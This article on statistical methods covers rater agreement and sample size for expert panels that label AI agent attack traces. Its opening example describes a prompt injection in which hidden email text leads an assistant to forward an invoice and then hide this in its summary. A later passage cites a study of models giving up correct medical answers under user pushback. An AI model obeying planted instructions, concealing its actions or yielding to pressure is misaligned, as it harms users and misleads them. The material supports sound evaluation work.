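# Labelling AI agent attacks with small expert panels: statistical power, agreement between raters, and what three engineers can establish

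## What experts label and how their agreement is measured

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a web browser or an email account. Security evaluations test how easily an outsider can make an agent cause harm, and how often an agent causes harm without being asked to. The testers run the agent and record what it reads and does. Often, a panel of two or three people with security skills then decides what happened. Their labels determine the published share of successful attacks and the measured accuracy of any software that later takes over the labelling. The reliability of these figures depends on how many attacks the panel labelled, how many people sat on it, and how often they independently gave the same answer.

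A trace is the record of an agent's instructions, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer in one run. An agent attack is an attempt to make an agent do harm, or a harmful action by an agent, as recorded in a trace. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them seems to come from a supplier. White text under the signature tells any AI reading the email to forward the latest invoice to an outside address and then delete the message. The assistant finds the invoice and sends it, but its attempt to delete the message fails with a permission error. It then gives the user a summary that doesn't mention the instruction, the forwarded invoice or the failed deletion.

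The people who label such a trace, called raters, typically judge whether the attack succeeded, by what route it came in, and how severe it was. Competent raters can disagree on each. One engineer says the attack succeeded because the invoice left the company, while another says it failed because the agent did not carry out the whole instruction, including the deletion. For the route, one writes "planted instruction in an email" and another writes "data theft", which is the effect of the attack rather than its route. Severity depends on what the invoice contained, which the trace may not show.

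An item is the unit that receives a label, which is a whole trace here and a single tool call in other studies. Raters label items independently, then settle their differences by discussion or by bringing in another person. This second step is called adjudication. Agreement figures are meaningful only for labels given before adjudication, because adjudication removes the disagreements.

Panels stay small because expert labelling is slow and expensive. A rater has to understand shell commands and permission errors, and a long trace may contain only one step that matters. At fifteen minutes a trace, one engineer needs 25 hours to label 100 traces. If three engineers each label all of them, that is 75 hours of work at security specialists' rates. Similar limits apply in other fields. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*,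 recommend at least two raters for every item, but they could employ only one expert for their own study, which labelled 591 papers on text datasets and took over 100 hours.

### The coefficients

When R raters each answer yes or no on N items, y is the number of yes answers an item receives, n is the number of no answers, and p is the share of yes answers among all N × R labels.

With two raters, observed agreement is the share of items on which they gave the same label. A third rater forces a choice, because one could count only unanimous items, or count majorities. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for clinical researchers, describe the most common solution, which is to average over all pairs of raters:

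observed agreement = Σ [y(y − 1) + n(n − 1)] / [N × R(R − 1)]

With three raters a unanimous item counts as 1 and a two-to-one split as 1/3, since one pair in three agrees.

Positive agreement ignores the items that everyone passes over. It is the chance that, when one engineer calls a trace a successful attack, a colleague does so too:

positive agreement = Σ y(y − 1) / [(R − 1) × Σ y]

Some agreement would come about even if the raters never opened the traces. Kappa coefficients correct for this by setting observed agreement against the agreement that chance alone would give:

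kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but its versions calculate chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, uses each rater's own rate of yes answers, a and b, so its chance term is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Fleiss' kappa, for any number of raters, uses the pooled rate p, so its chance term is p² + (1 − p)². Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older two-rater coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa.

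Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For complete yes/no labels, it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, trace the whole difference to the factor M/(M − 1), where M is the total number of labels. Alpha's expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p) multiplied by this factor, where p is the proportion of yes labels, so the two coefficients converge as M grows. Alpha is useful in practice because it allows missing labels and ordered scales.

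The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which keeps the kappa formula but replaces the chance term with 2p(1 − p). When yes is rare, this term is small, whereas the chance term in Fleiss' kappa is close to 1. The question about route has more than two possible answers, so it needs the general form of the AC1 chance term, which *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives as the sum of p(1 − p) over all q labels, divided by q − 1.

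Severity labels are ordered, so "high" against "critical" is a smaller disagreement than "low" against "critical". The weighted form, AC2, gives partial credit when two labels differ but are close. *PrivDev* (2026), a paper on software privacy, takes the distance between two labels as a fraction of the whole scale, squares it, and subtracts the result from 1 to get the credit. On a four-level severity scale, neighbouring labels get 0.89, labels two levels apart get 0.56, and labels at opposite ends get 0.

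Last comes the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which statisticians developed for numerical ratings. It is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from raters and error)

For yes/no labels, the kappas are closely related to the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Vanbelle and colleagues explain that Fleiss' kappa nearly equals the ICC from the simplest model used to calculate it once there are more than about 20 items.

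### One hundred traces and three engineers

In an invented example, three engineers label the same 100 traces for whether the attack succeeded. All three answer no on 84 traces and yes on 6. Exactly one engineer answers yes on 5 traces, and exactly two answer yes on the remaining 5. Panels commonly label sets of traces like this one, with few successful attacks.

All three pairs of raters agree on each of the 90 unanimous traces, and one of the three pairs agrees on each of the ten splits, so observed agreement is (90 + 10/3)/100 = 0.93. Of the 300 labels, 6 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 33 are yes, so p = 0.11.

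The chance term in Fleiss' kappa is 0.11² + 0.89² = 0.804, so kappa is (0.933 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.66. Alpha and an ICC computed from the same 300 labels are also 0.66.

Positive agreement compares each of the 33 yes labels with the two other engineers' labels for the same trace, which gives 66 comparisons. The six traces that all three engineers labelled yes give 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 matches, and the five traces with two yes labels give 10. Positive agreement is therefore 46/66 = 0.70.

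For AC1 the chance term is 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.196, and the coefficient is (0.933 − 0.196)/(1 − 0.196) = 0.92.

All three figures are correct, but an engineer who wanted the panel to look good would report the 0.93 or the 0.92, and a critic would report the 0.66. The figures differ because yes answers are rare. Observed agreement (0.93) is an average of positive agreement (0.70), weighted 0.11, and negative agreement (0.96), weighted 0.89, so it mostly reflects agreement on the easy negatives. In the table, the ten split traces stay the same and only the mix of the other 90 changes.

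| Unanimous no | Unanimous yes | Share of yes labels | Observed agreement | Positive agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 84 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

In the bottom row, the three engineers never unanimously label a trace a successful attack, yet observed agreement is unchanged and AC1 is at its highest.

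In *Causality in Requirements Artifacts* (Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues, 2021), six people labelled sentences from software requirements, with two people labelling each of 3,000 sentences. One question was whether a sentence about cause and effect contains a cue word such as "if". The two readers gave the same answer on 93.1% of 499 sentences, but Cohen's kappa was 0.02 and AC1 was 0.93. Kappa was low because the readers almost never agreed on the rare answer, no cue word. Both chose it for one sentence, and only one of them chose it for 34 others, so positive agreement on that answer is 0.06. Frattini and colleagues considered AC1 more meaningful and judged their labels reliable. That is defensible for the common answer, but if the rare answer had been "the attack succeeded", the labels would have been close to useless for finding successful attacks.

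### What counts as good agreement

Klie and colleagues found in their survey that papers introducing text datasets often report an agreement figure without interpreting it. Papers that do interpret it often use the labels from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On that scale, agreement is poor if kappa is negative, slight from 0 to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

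Landis and Koch introduced these names to discuss one data set, two neurologists' diagnoses of patients with suspected multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha are stricter. According to Klie and colleagues, he considers labels reliable at 0.8 or more, accepts only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and considers labels unreliable below that. He later called 0.8 the absolute minimum and preferred 0.9.

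These thresholds are conventions, and Klie and colleagues find no theoretical basis for any of them. For example, the labels on the 100 traces give a kappa of 0.66, which Landis and Koch call "substantial" agreement, but they also give an alpha of 0.661, just below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions.

### The dispute over rare labels

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether kappa's fall at low prevalence, when few items truly carry the label, is a defect. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) presents the clearest case against kappa. In its example, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not and agree on 94% of them, yet Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, is −0.03. Gwet considers this the opposite of what any sensible person would conclude and blames the term for chance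 agreement, which treats every label as a possible guess.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that raters guess only on the cases they cannot decide, and that each guess is a coin toss. Chance agreement is then half the probability that at least one rater guessed. Nobody can observe who guessed, so Gwet approximates that probability by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and near 0 when one label dominates. The AC1 chance term is therefore 2p(1 − p). I think most readers would consider the approximation the weakest step, because an even split of labels may just as well come from an even mix of cases as from guessing.

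Gwet also argues that kappa can change even when the raters' skill does not. If two raters each recognise yes cases and no cases equally well, and err independently, prevalence affects their kappa but not their observed agreement. For example, two such engineers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of traces, whatever share of the attacks succeeded. By Gwet's formulas, their kappa is 0.81 when half the attacks succeeded, 0.45 when 5% did, and 0.14 when 1% did.

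Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, argue against using AC1 in place of kappa. The term 2p(1 − p) in AC1 is the probability that two independent raters with the same rate of yes answers disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. Vach and Gerke find this counterintuitive, and it makes the coefficient rise as a label becomes rarer. In one of their examples, two raters each answer yes on 90% of items, so they must agree on at least 80% of the items. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

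Random labelling can also produce a high AC1. When Menzner and Leidner simulated raters who ignored the items and answered yes 20% of the time, AC1 averaged about 0.53 and the Fleiss-type coefficient about 0. At the three engineers' yes rate of 11%, the same calculation gives an AC1 of 0.76 for random labelling, only 0.16 below the engineers' 0.92.

Defenders of kappa also argue that a low value can be accurate. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with a point that Kraemer and colleagues made in 2002, that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a population whose members are nearly all alike. The 125 people in Gwet's own example are nearly all alike. One rater put two of them in the rare category, and the other put five different people there.

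Gwet's AC1 tracked true reliability more closely than kappa or alpha in an experiment with known right answers. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had over 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen, and assembled 384 rating sessions from 9,950 pairs of judgements. They defined true reliability as observed agreement minus lucky agreement, which they took to be twice the agreement on wrong answers. Plain observed agreement accounted for 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 for 72%, and kappa and alpha for 31% each. In the most lopsided sessions, where one answer was right 99% of the time, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04.

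That is good evidence that people guess less than kappa's chance term implies. It is weaker evidence about rare attacks, because the yardstick counts every honest match equally, and when one answer is much more common than the other, nearly all the matches are on that answer. A security panel is mainly there to identify the rare attacks, and for this purpose positive agreement, reported with the raw counts, is more informative than either coefficient. Menzner and Leidner recommend naming the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting observed agreement, prevalence and at least one alternative coefficient with it.

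The 1977 Landis–Koch labels do not transfer to AC1. Vach and Gerke object that the labels are meant for kappa and that AC1 is usually higher, often much higher. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that locate events in video, still uses the scale to describe its AC1 values as "substantial to near-perfect". Its quality checks, most of which ended in "acceptable", have an overall AC1 of 0.879.

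### Right labels, and other raters

All these coefficients measure reliability, which is whether repeated labelling gives the same labels. Validity is whether the labels are correct. Klie and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Suppose the tool output in the email trace reads "message sent", but the company's mail server blocked the message a second later. If three engineers read the output and all answer yes, they agree perfectly, but their label is wrong because the invoice never left the company. Checking whether a majority label is correct requires evidence from outside the panel.

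Agreement figures also depend on two samples: the 100 traces, out of all those the panel might have labelled, and the three engineers, out of all those who might have sat on it. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that earlier formulas for the uncertainty of agreement coefficients accounted for the sampling of items but not of raters. Labelling 1,000 traces instead of 100 would estimate more precisely how often these three engineers agree with one another, but would reveal very little about how often a fourth would agree with them.

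A hypothetical dataset in Vanbelle and colleagues shows how much agreement can depend on who is on a small panel. Five obstetricians classify the same 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between 6 and 9 recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 12. Average pairwise agreement is 0.73, and the many-rater version of Cohen's kappa is 0.45. Without the fifth obstetrician, the figures rise to 0.88 and 0.75. The five obstetricians can form ten different panels of three, whose observed agreement on the same 20 recordings ranges from 0.60 to 0.90.

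## Statistical theory: how many attacks a panel must label

The three engineers' kappa of 0.66 comes from 100 of the thousands of traces that the same agent could have produced. Another 100 would have given a different kappa, even with the same engineers labelling them. If only these three engineers' agreement matters, all the uncertainty comes from the choice of traces, and standard formulas give its size.

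### An interval for the 100 traces

Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, gives a formula that works for any number of raters. Each trace receives a score, and the average of the scores is kappa:

score = (a − e)/(1 − e) − 2(1 − kappa)(eᵢ − e)/(1 − e)

Here a is the share of rater pairs that agree on the trace (1 or 1/3 with three raters), and e is the overall chance agreement, 0.804. The trace's own chance term, eᵢ, is the mean of the overall frequencies of the three labels it received. A trace with one yes and two noes has eᵢ = (0.11 + 0.89 + 0.89)/3 = 0.63.

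| Labels on the trace | Traces | Score | Sum of squared distances from kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three no | 84 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| Three yes | 6 | 3.41 | 45.5 |
| One yes | 5 | −1.80 | 30.2 |
| Two yes | 5 | −0.89 | 12.1 |

The last column adds up to 88.0. Dividing by 100 × 99 gives the variance of kappa, 0.0089, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.094. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.47 to 0.84. On the Landis and Koch scale, that range runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

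The 84 traces that no rater flagged add almost nothing to the sum. The width of the interval depends on the other 16, so a set of 100 traces can be a small sample.

The same kind of calculation gives intervals for the other figures:

| Figure | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Positive agreement | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
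| Fleiss' kappa | 0.66 | 0.47 to 0.84 |

The easy negatives make observed agreement and AC1 look precise, but positive agreement is nearly as uncertain as kappa.

A published study of about the same size has a similarly wide interval. In *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score* (Delli Carpini, Giannella and colleagues, 2023), three surgeons judged whether 110 women had wound infections after a caesarean section. Each surgeon found no infection in 82% to 88% of the women. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 (interval 0.41 to 0.76) under the standard criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control.

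Many software packages give an interval that is too narrow. They use a standard error that Fleiss and two colleagues derived in 1979 on the assumption that raters agree only by chance. For yes/no labels it reduces to √(2/[N × R(R − 1)]), which ignores the observed kappa. For the 100 traces it is 0.058, which would give an interval from 0.55 to 0.77. Gwet tested both formulas on a simulated population of 3,500 subjects and seven raters, drawing 100,000 samples of each size. With 50 subjects, intervals from the 1979 formula contained the true kappa 56% of the time, compared with 95% for the new formula. According to Vanbelle and colleagues, the usual many-rater procedures in SPSS, Stata and SAS, and the R package irr, give a standard error that is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. The R package irrCAC gives one that is valid for intervals.

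### How many items a given precision takes

To plan a study, the calculation has to run the other way, from a target width to a number of items. For two raters and a yes/no label, Bloch and Kraemer published the large-sample variance of the intraclass kappa in 1989. This is the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa, and Donner and Eliasziw later built planning methods on the same model. With p for the expected share of yes labels, the variance is:

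variance = (1 − kappa)/N × [(1 − kappa)(1 − 2 × kappa) + kappa(2 − kappa)/(2p(1 − p))]

The last term grows quickly as yes labels become rare. Suppose two engineers expect a kappa of 0.65 and want a 95% interval of ±0.10. The number of items they must both label depends heavily on p:

| Share of yes labels | Items needed | Splits to expect among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 222 | 39 |
| 20% | 355 | 40 |
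| 10% | 642 | 40 |
| 5% | 1,228 | 41 |

At fifteen minutes a trace, labelling the traces in the 10% row takes each engineer 160 hours. The last column suggests that, as a rule of thumb, the pair must label until they have disagreed about 40 times to reach this precision at this kappa, however rare the attacks are. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) works through a case with a kappa of 0.70 and an even split of labels, where a margin of ±0.05 requires 784 patients.

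Adding a third engineer reduces the number of traces needed. If the mix of labels stayed the same as in the 100 traces, three engineers would need about 340 traces for a margin of ±0.10, while two engineers with the same kappa and share of yes labels would need about 580.

The formula assumes that both raters say yes equally often. Under that model it also applies to Cohen's kappa, since Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that the two coefficients have equivalent variances in large samples. Real raters differ somewhat in how often they say yes. Parpia, Koval and Donner found in *Evaluation of confidence intervals for the kappa statistic* that intervals from Donner and Eliasziw's method remain usable when the two rates differ by less than 10%.

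Some planners use a simpler formula from Cohen, which treats chance agreement as a fixed number. Cesana and Antonelli (2026), in *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for the Precision and the Testing*, call this formula incorrect but acceptable as a first approximation. In the example above, it gives the same 222 items at 50%, and 700 instead of 642 at 10%, so it does not underestimate the sample size here.

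In all such plans, the planned interval width is what an average sample would give, and about half of all studies will end up with a wider interval. Cesana and Antonelli recommend raising the number of items until the chance of reaching the target width is at least 80%. The figures in the table are therefore minimums.

### Testing against a useful benchmark

Papers often report that their kappa differs significantly from zero. This shows only that the raters agreed more than they would by labelling at random, which we would expect of three security engineers anyway. With 100 traces and three raters, any kappa above about 0.11 passes this test at the 5% level, although Landis and Koch would call a kappa of 0.11 "slight" agreement. With more labels, even smaller values pass. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues,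 2026) planned for five ratings on each of 200 dialogues, which gave an 80% chance of detecting an intraclass correlation of only 0.06.

Cesana and Antonelli consider zero an uninteresting benchmark and suggest testing instead against the lowest agreement anyone would accept, which they put at 0.4 or more. The three engineers' interval starts at 0.47, so they pass at 0.4 but would fail at 0.6.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Donner and Eliasziw calculate it from how often two raters would both say yes, both say no, or split at each value of kappa. When half the labels are yes, raters split on 20% of items at a kappa of 0.60 and on 15% at 0.70. The test compares the observed counts with those expected at the benchmark kappa, and distinguishing 20% from 15% takes a large sample. Monti and colleagues give a sample size of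 503 patients for 80% power. When only 10% of labels are yes, the split rates are 7.2% and 5.4%, so the same method gives about 1,340.

Small samples can distinguish only kappa values that are far apart. *Inter-rater reliability of a national acute stroke register* used Donner and Eliasziw's method to calculate that between 13 and 66 patients would be enough to distinguish a kappa of 0.90 from one of 0.40. Few security teams would learn much from that comparison, because a panel's poor agreement at 0.40 is obvious after an afternoon of labelling.

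Planners should check the sample sizes their software gives. *CATEKAPPA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a point-and-click program for these calculations. In its first example, the program calculates that two raters need 82 items to distinguish a kappa of 0.6 from 0.4 with 80% power when the labels are equally common. The method that produces Monti and colleagues' figure of 503 gives 165 for this example. A rough check supports the larger number. The raters would disagree on 30% of items at a kappa of 0.4 and on 20% at 0.6, and with 82 items a two-sided test would detect that difference only about half the time.

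### Planning for three or more raters

Adding raters increases the number of possible results for each trace. Three engineers can give it zero, one, two or three yes labels. Donner and Rotondi (2010), in *Sample Size Requirements for Interval Estimation of the Kappa Statistic*, extend sample size planning to three or more raters for yes/no labels. They focus on the lower limit of the confidence interval because a panel usually wants to show that its agreement is at least some value. For a given number of raters, they give the number of items needed for the expected lower limit to reach that value. They also give the expected lower limit for a fixed number of items, which suits a team with 100 traces and no budget for more.

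The R package kappaSize carries out these calculations for two to six raters and two to five categories. Given the expected kappa, the expected share of each label and the number of raters, it calculates the number of items needed for a chosen interval or a chosen power, or the expected lower limit for a fixed number of items. The interval functions print a warning when any expected count is below 5, according to the package's manual, Rotondi's *Sample Size Estimation Functions for Studies of Interobserver Agreement*.

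Delli Carpini and colleagues used kappaSize to plan their study of wound infections. They expected a kappa of 0.5, with 9% of women having a superficial infection and 1% a deep one, and calculated that they needed 102 patients for a confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.7. The resulting interval was slightly narrower than planned, but 1% of 102 is about one patient, so the sample could provide almost no information about agreement on deep infections. An attack panel that labels one trace in a hundred "critical" has the same problem.

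Vanbelle and colleagues base sample size on observed agreement instead of kappa. Assuming that 35% of heart recordings are abnormal, they calculate how many a panel of obstetricians must classify to get a 95% interval no more than 0.10 wide around an agreement of 0.80, and how many to have 80% power to tell an agreement of 0.85 from 0.80.

| Raters | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
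| Items for the interval | 144 | 144 | 121 | 111 | 106 | 95 |
| Items for the test | 191 | 138 | 111 | 91 | 78 | 68 |

A short calculation reproduces the figure of 144 for three raters. Agreement of 0.80 means the panel splits on 30% of items, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8. The variance for a single item is (2/3)² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.093, and 1.96 × √(0.093/N) falls to 0.05 when N reaches 144. This calculation does not use the share of abnormal recordings, so the assumed 35% affects only the larger panels.

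Adding raters reduces the number of traces needed but not necessarily the total labelling time. At fifteen minutes a trace, three engineers labelling 144 traces take 108 hours in total, while eight engineers labelling 95 traces take 190. For the test, the totals are nearly equal, at 143 hours for three engineers and 136 for eight. A team that cares only about its own three engineers has little reason to recruit five more for precision, though it may want them for other reasons.

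The targets in the table do not apply to rare attacks. Agreement of 80% corresponds to a kappa of 0.56 when 35% of labels are yes, but to −0.11 when 10% are yes, as in Vach and Gerke's example.

Severity ratings need a separate sample-size plan because partial credit for near misses changes the variance. In *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) give a procedure for finding the minimum number of raters and items for ordered scales. Cesana and Antonelli find that, with two raters, weighted kappa requires considerably more items than unweighted kappa, and they advise against weighting unless the study requires it.

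### What unanimity proves

A panel that agrees on every trace in a small sample may still disagree on others. Suppose the three engineers label 30 traces and are unanimous on every one. If they split on a share s of all traces in the long run, the probability of seeing no split in 30 is (1 − s)³⁰. This stays above 5% until s reaches 9.5%, so the result is compatible with a split rate of nearly 10%. They split at about this rate on the 100 traces, where kappa was only 0.66.

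If a panel labels n traces without a split, the 95% upper confidence limit on its split rate is roughly 3/n. The exact calculation requires 59 traces without a split to rule out a rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%.

Unanimity proves even less when attacks are rare. If all 30 traces received three "no" votes, kappa is undefined, because observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. If 27 received three "no" votes and 3 received three "yes" votes, kappa is a perfect 1, but the panel has agreed on only three attacks. Among traces that at least one engineer flags, the true rate of split votes could still be as high as 63%.

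### Many labels from few traces

The formulas so far assume that each item tells the panel something new. Tool calls from the same trace often don't. If two engineers disagree about whether reading a customer's file counts as harm, they will disagree each time the agent opens another one. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items from the same cluster. For kappa, the correlation that matters is mainly in whether the raters agree on each item, rather than in the labels themselves.

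Suppose a panel labels 1,000 tool calls, 20 from each of 50 traces, and the correlation within each trace is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 calls give about as much information as 208 independent ones. An interval that ignores the clustering is less than half as wide as it should be. Labelling more calls from the same 50 traces hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would give an effective sample size of only 250. Spreading the same 1,000 calls over 100 traces raises it from 208 to 357.

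The same thing happens at the level of attack templates when a test suite reuses a planted instruction across many tasks. A hundred traces built from ten templates may contain only ten kinds of disagreement.

*Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026) shows a sound way to set a sample size, which is to count patients rather than the decisions made about them. Raters judged ten possible reasons for a catheter in each patient. The study calculated that it needed 108 patients to tell a kappa of 0.80 from 0.60, and it enrolled 117, which produced 1,170 decisions.

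Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, corrected for clustering when they planned their sample size. They studied whether language models abandon correct medical answers when a user objects, and needed human labels to check an LLM judge. They needed 173 independent items to tell a kappa of 0.80 from 0.60. Their items came in groups of 48 about the same medical question, and they assumed a correlation of 0.05 within each group, so the design effect was 1 + 47 × 0.05 = 3.35 and the requirement rose to about 580. Having two people label every item reduced this by a quarter, to 435, and they labelled 480.

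The required number of items depends heavily on the correlation, which is assumed here. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the design effect would be 10.4 and the requirement about 1,350 items. A team can label a small pilot set to estimate the correlation instead of guessing it.

### Oversampling rare attacks

If few attacks succeed, a random sample spends most of the engineers' time on traces in which nothing happened. The usual remedy is to label more of the suspicious ones. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 traces and a simple filter flags 800 of them, for example because data went to an outside address. The panel labels 200 traces from each group:

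| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in the archive | 800 | 9,200 |
| Traces labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Three yes | 90 | 0 |
| Two yes | 15 | 0 |
| One yes | 15 | 4 |
| Three no | 80 | 196 |
| Weight of each labelled trace | 4 | 46 |

A random sample would have needed about 2,500 traces to include 90 unanimous attacks. But the 400 labelled traces are not representative of the archive. Fleiss' kappa calculated directly from them is 0.85, and positive agreement is 0.89. Estimates for the whole archive must weight each trace by the number it represents, which is 800/200 = 4 for a flagged trace and 9,200/200 = 46 for an unflagged one. With these weights, kappa falls to 0.78 and positive agreement to 0.79.

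Both sets of figures are valid. The unweighted kappa measures agreement on a balanced test set, while the weighted kappa measures agreement on the mix of traces the agent actually produced. A team can calculate the weighted kappa only if it recorded how it chose the traces, and cannot calculate it if it hand-picked interesting cases.

Oversampling also improves kappa's precision only slightly. The weighted kappa has a margin of about ±0.11, compared with about ±0.12 for 400 random traces. Almost 90% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, where four split traces represent 184 in the archive. Labelling 100 flagged and 300 unflagged traces would have reduced the margin to about ±0.10. The filter helps find attacks to study, but the panel still has to label many traces that look harmless.

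Kappa in a balanced sample can differ greatly from kappa over all trials. Ping and colleagues balanced their sample so that the judge had answered yes on half the items, although the models gave in to the user in only 4.65% of all eligible trials. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the reconciled human labels was 0.866, which in a balanced sample means that they matched on 93% of items. If mismatches were equally common among the judge's yes and no verdicts, kappa over all trials would be about 0.53. If every mismatch were a yes that the humans rejected, it would be about 0.92. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the balanced kappa alone, so a study should publish the counts of matches and mismatches for each verdict.

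### When to use a bootstrap

The interval of 0.47 to 0.84 relies on kappa being roughly normally distributed across samples. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that such intervals become unreliable in small studies, such as those with two raters and fewer than 30 items, and when agreement is above about 0.90. An agreement coefficient cannot exceed 1, so near that limit its distribution has a longer tail below than above. Panels that label rare attacks often have agreement this high, and the three engineers' observed agreement was 0.93.

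Vanbelle and colleagues name the bootstrap as an alternative. A program draws 100 traces at random from the 100 labelled ones, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each trace keeps its three labels. The program calculates kappa for the new set, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. About 6% of these sets will contain two or fewer unanimous attacks, so the interval reflects how much kappa changes when few or none are drawn.

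The program must draw data the same way the team collected it. If the items are tool calls, it must draw whole traces. If the team oversampled flagged traces, it must draw from the flagged and unflagged groups separately and apply the weights each time.

A bootstrap cannot account for disagreements that are absent from the sample. If the panel is unanimous on all 30 traces, every resample is unanimous too, and the interval shrinks to a single point at perfect agreement. The (1 − s)³⁰ calculation is the right one in that case. Having few clusters causes a milder version of this problem. Ping and colleagues planned to resample whole medical questions, which is the correct unit, but their 480 items came from only ten questions, so one unusual question could shift the interval considerably.

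## Statistical theory: how far three raters can represent other experts

The intervals so far cover how often the same three engineers would agree on other traces. People who use a published attack dataset usually also need their own engineers to agree roughly with its labels, or the labels don't help them. Anyone planning a larger panel needs to know how widely engineers differ. People therefore end up using one kappa to support three separate claims: that these three engineers agree, that any two comparable experts would agree about as often, and that experts differ by a certain amount.

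Labelling more traces can make the claim about these three engineers as precise as needed. It can make the other two claims more precise only up to a limit that depends on how many engineers took part.

### One kappa from two different panels

The panel split two to one on ten of the 100 traces. If one engineer dissented on four of those ten and the other two dissented on three each, then each pair of engineers agreed on 93 or 94 traces.

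Now suppose one engineer was the odd one out on all ten, answering yes alone on five and no alone on the other five. The other two agree on every trace, so their kappa is 1, but each of them has a kappa of only 0.49 with the third engineer. Fleiss' kappa is 0.66 for both panels, with the same interval of 0.47 to 0.84, because neither calculation takes account of who gave which label.

A two-to-one split among the raters hardly matters for a claim about only these three people, but it matters a great deal for a claim about other engineers, because the next one to label the traces might agree with either side.

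Gwet's 2008 paper on randomly selected raters adds this uncertainty to the variance:

variance = variance from items + (4/R) × variance of the raters' individual coefficients

A rater's individual coefficient is that rater's chance-corrected agreement with the whole panel. The factor 4/R arises because each rater belongs to a share 2/R of all pairs, so swapping one rater for another moves the average by 2/R times the difference between their coefficients. Squaring 2/R and summing over the R raters gives R × (2/R)² = 4/R.

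In the panel with the loner, the raters contribute a standard error of 0.093, almost the same as the 0.094 from the traces. The table shows the effect of more labelling, assuming that the mix of labels stays the same and that the three engineers are a random draw from a large pool.

| Traces | Interval for these three | Interval for engineers in general |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 to 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.92 |
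| 1,000 | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.47 to 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.84 |

Labelling 10,000 traces would take each engineer 2,500 hours. The interval for engineers in general would then be about as wide as the interval for these three engineers was after 100 traces.

If the engineers were each the lone dissenter about equally often, differences between raters contribute only about 0.02 and the interval barely widens. This is limited reassurance, because the formula estimates how much engineers vary from only three numbers, and three similar people can easily come from a varied profession.

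In Gwet's example, nine psychologists sorted 40 computer-modified images of adolescents into five stages of physical development, with a kappa of 0.62. The standard error was 0.045 from the images, 0.055 from the psychologists and 0.073 from both together. Counting only the error from the images gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.71, so the researchers could conclude that kappa is above 0.50. Including the error from the psychologists widens the interval to 0.48 to 0.77, which no longer supports that conclusion.

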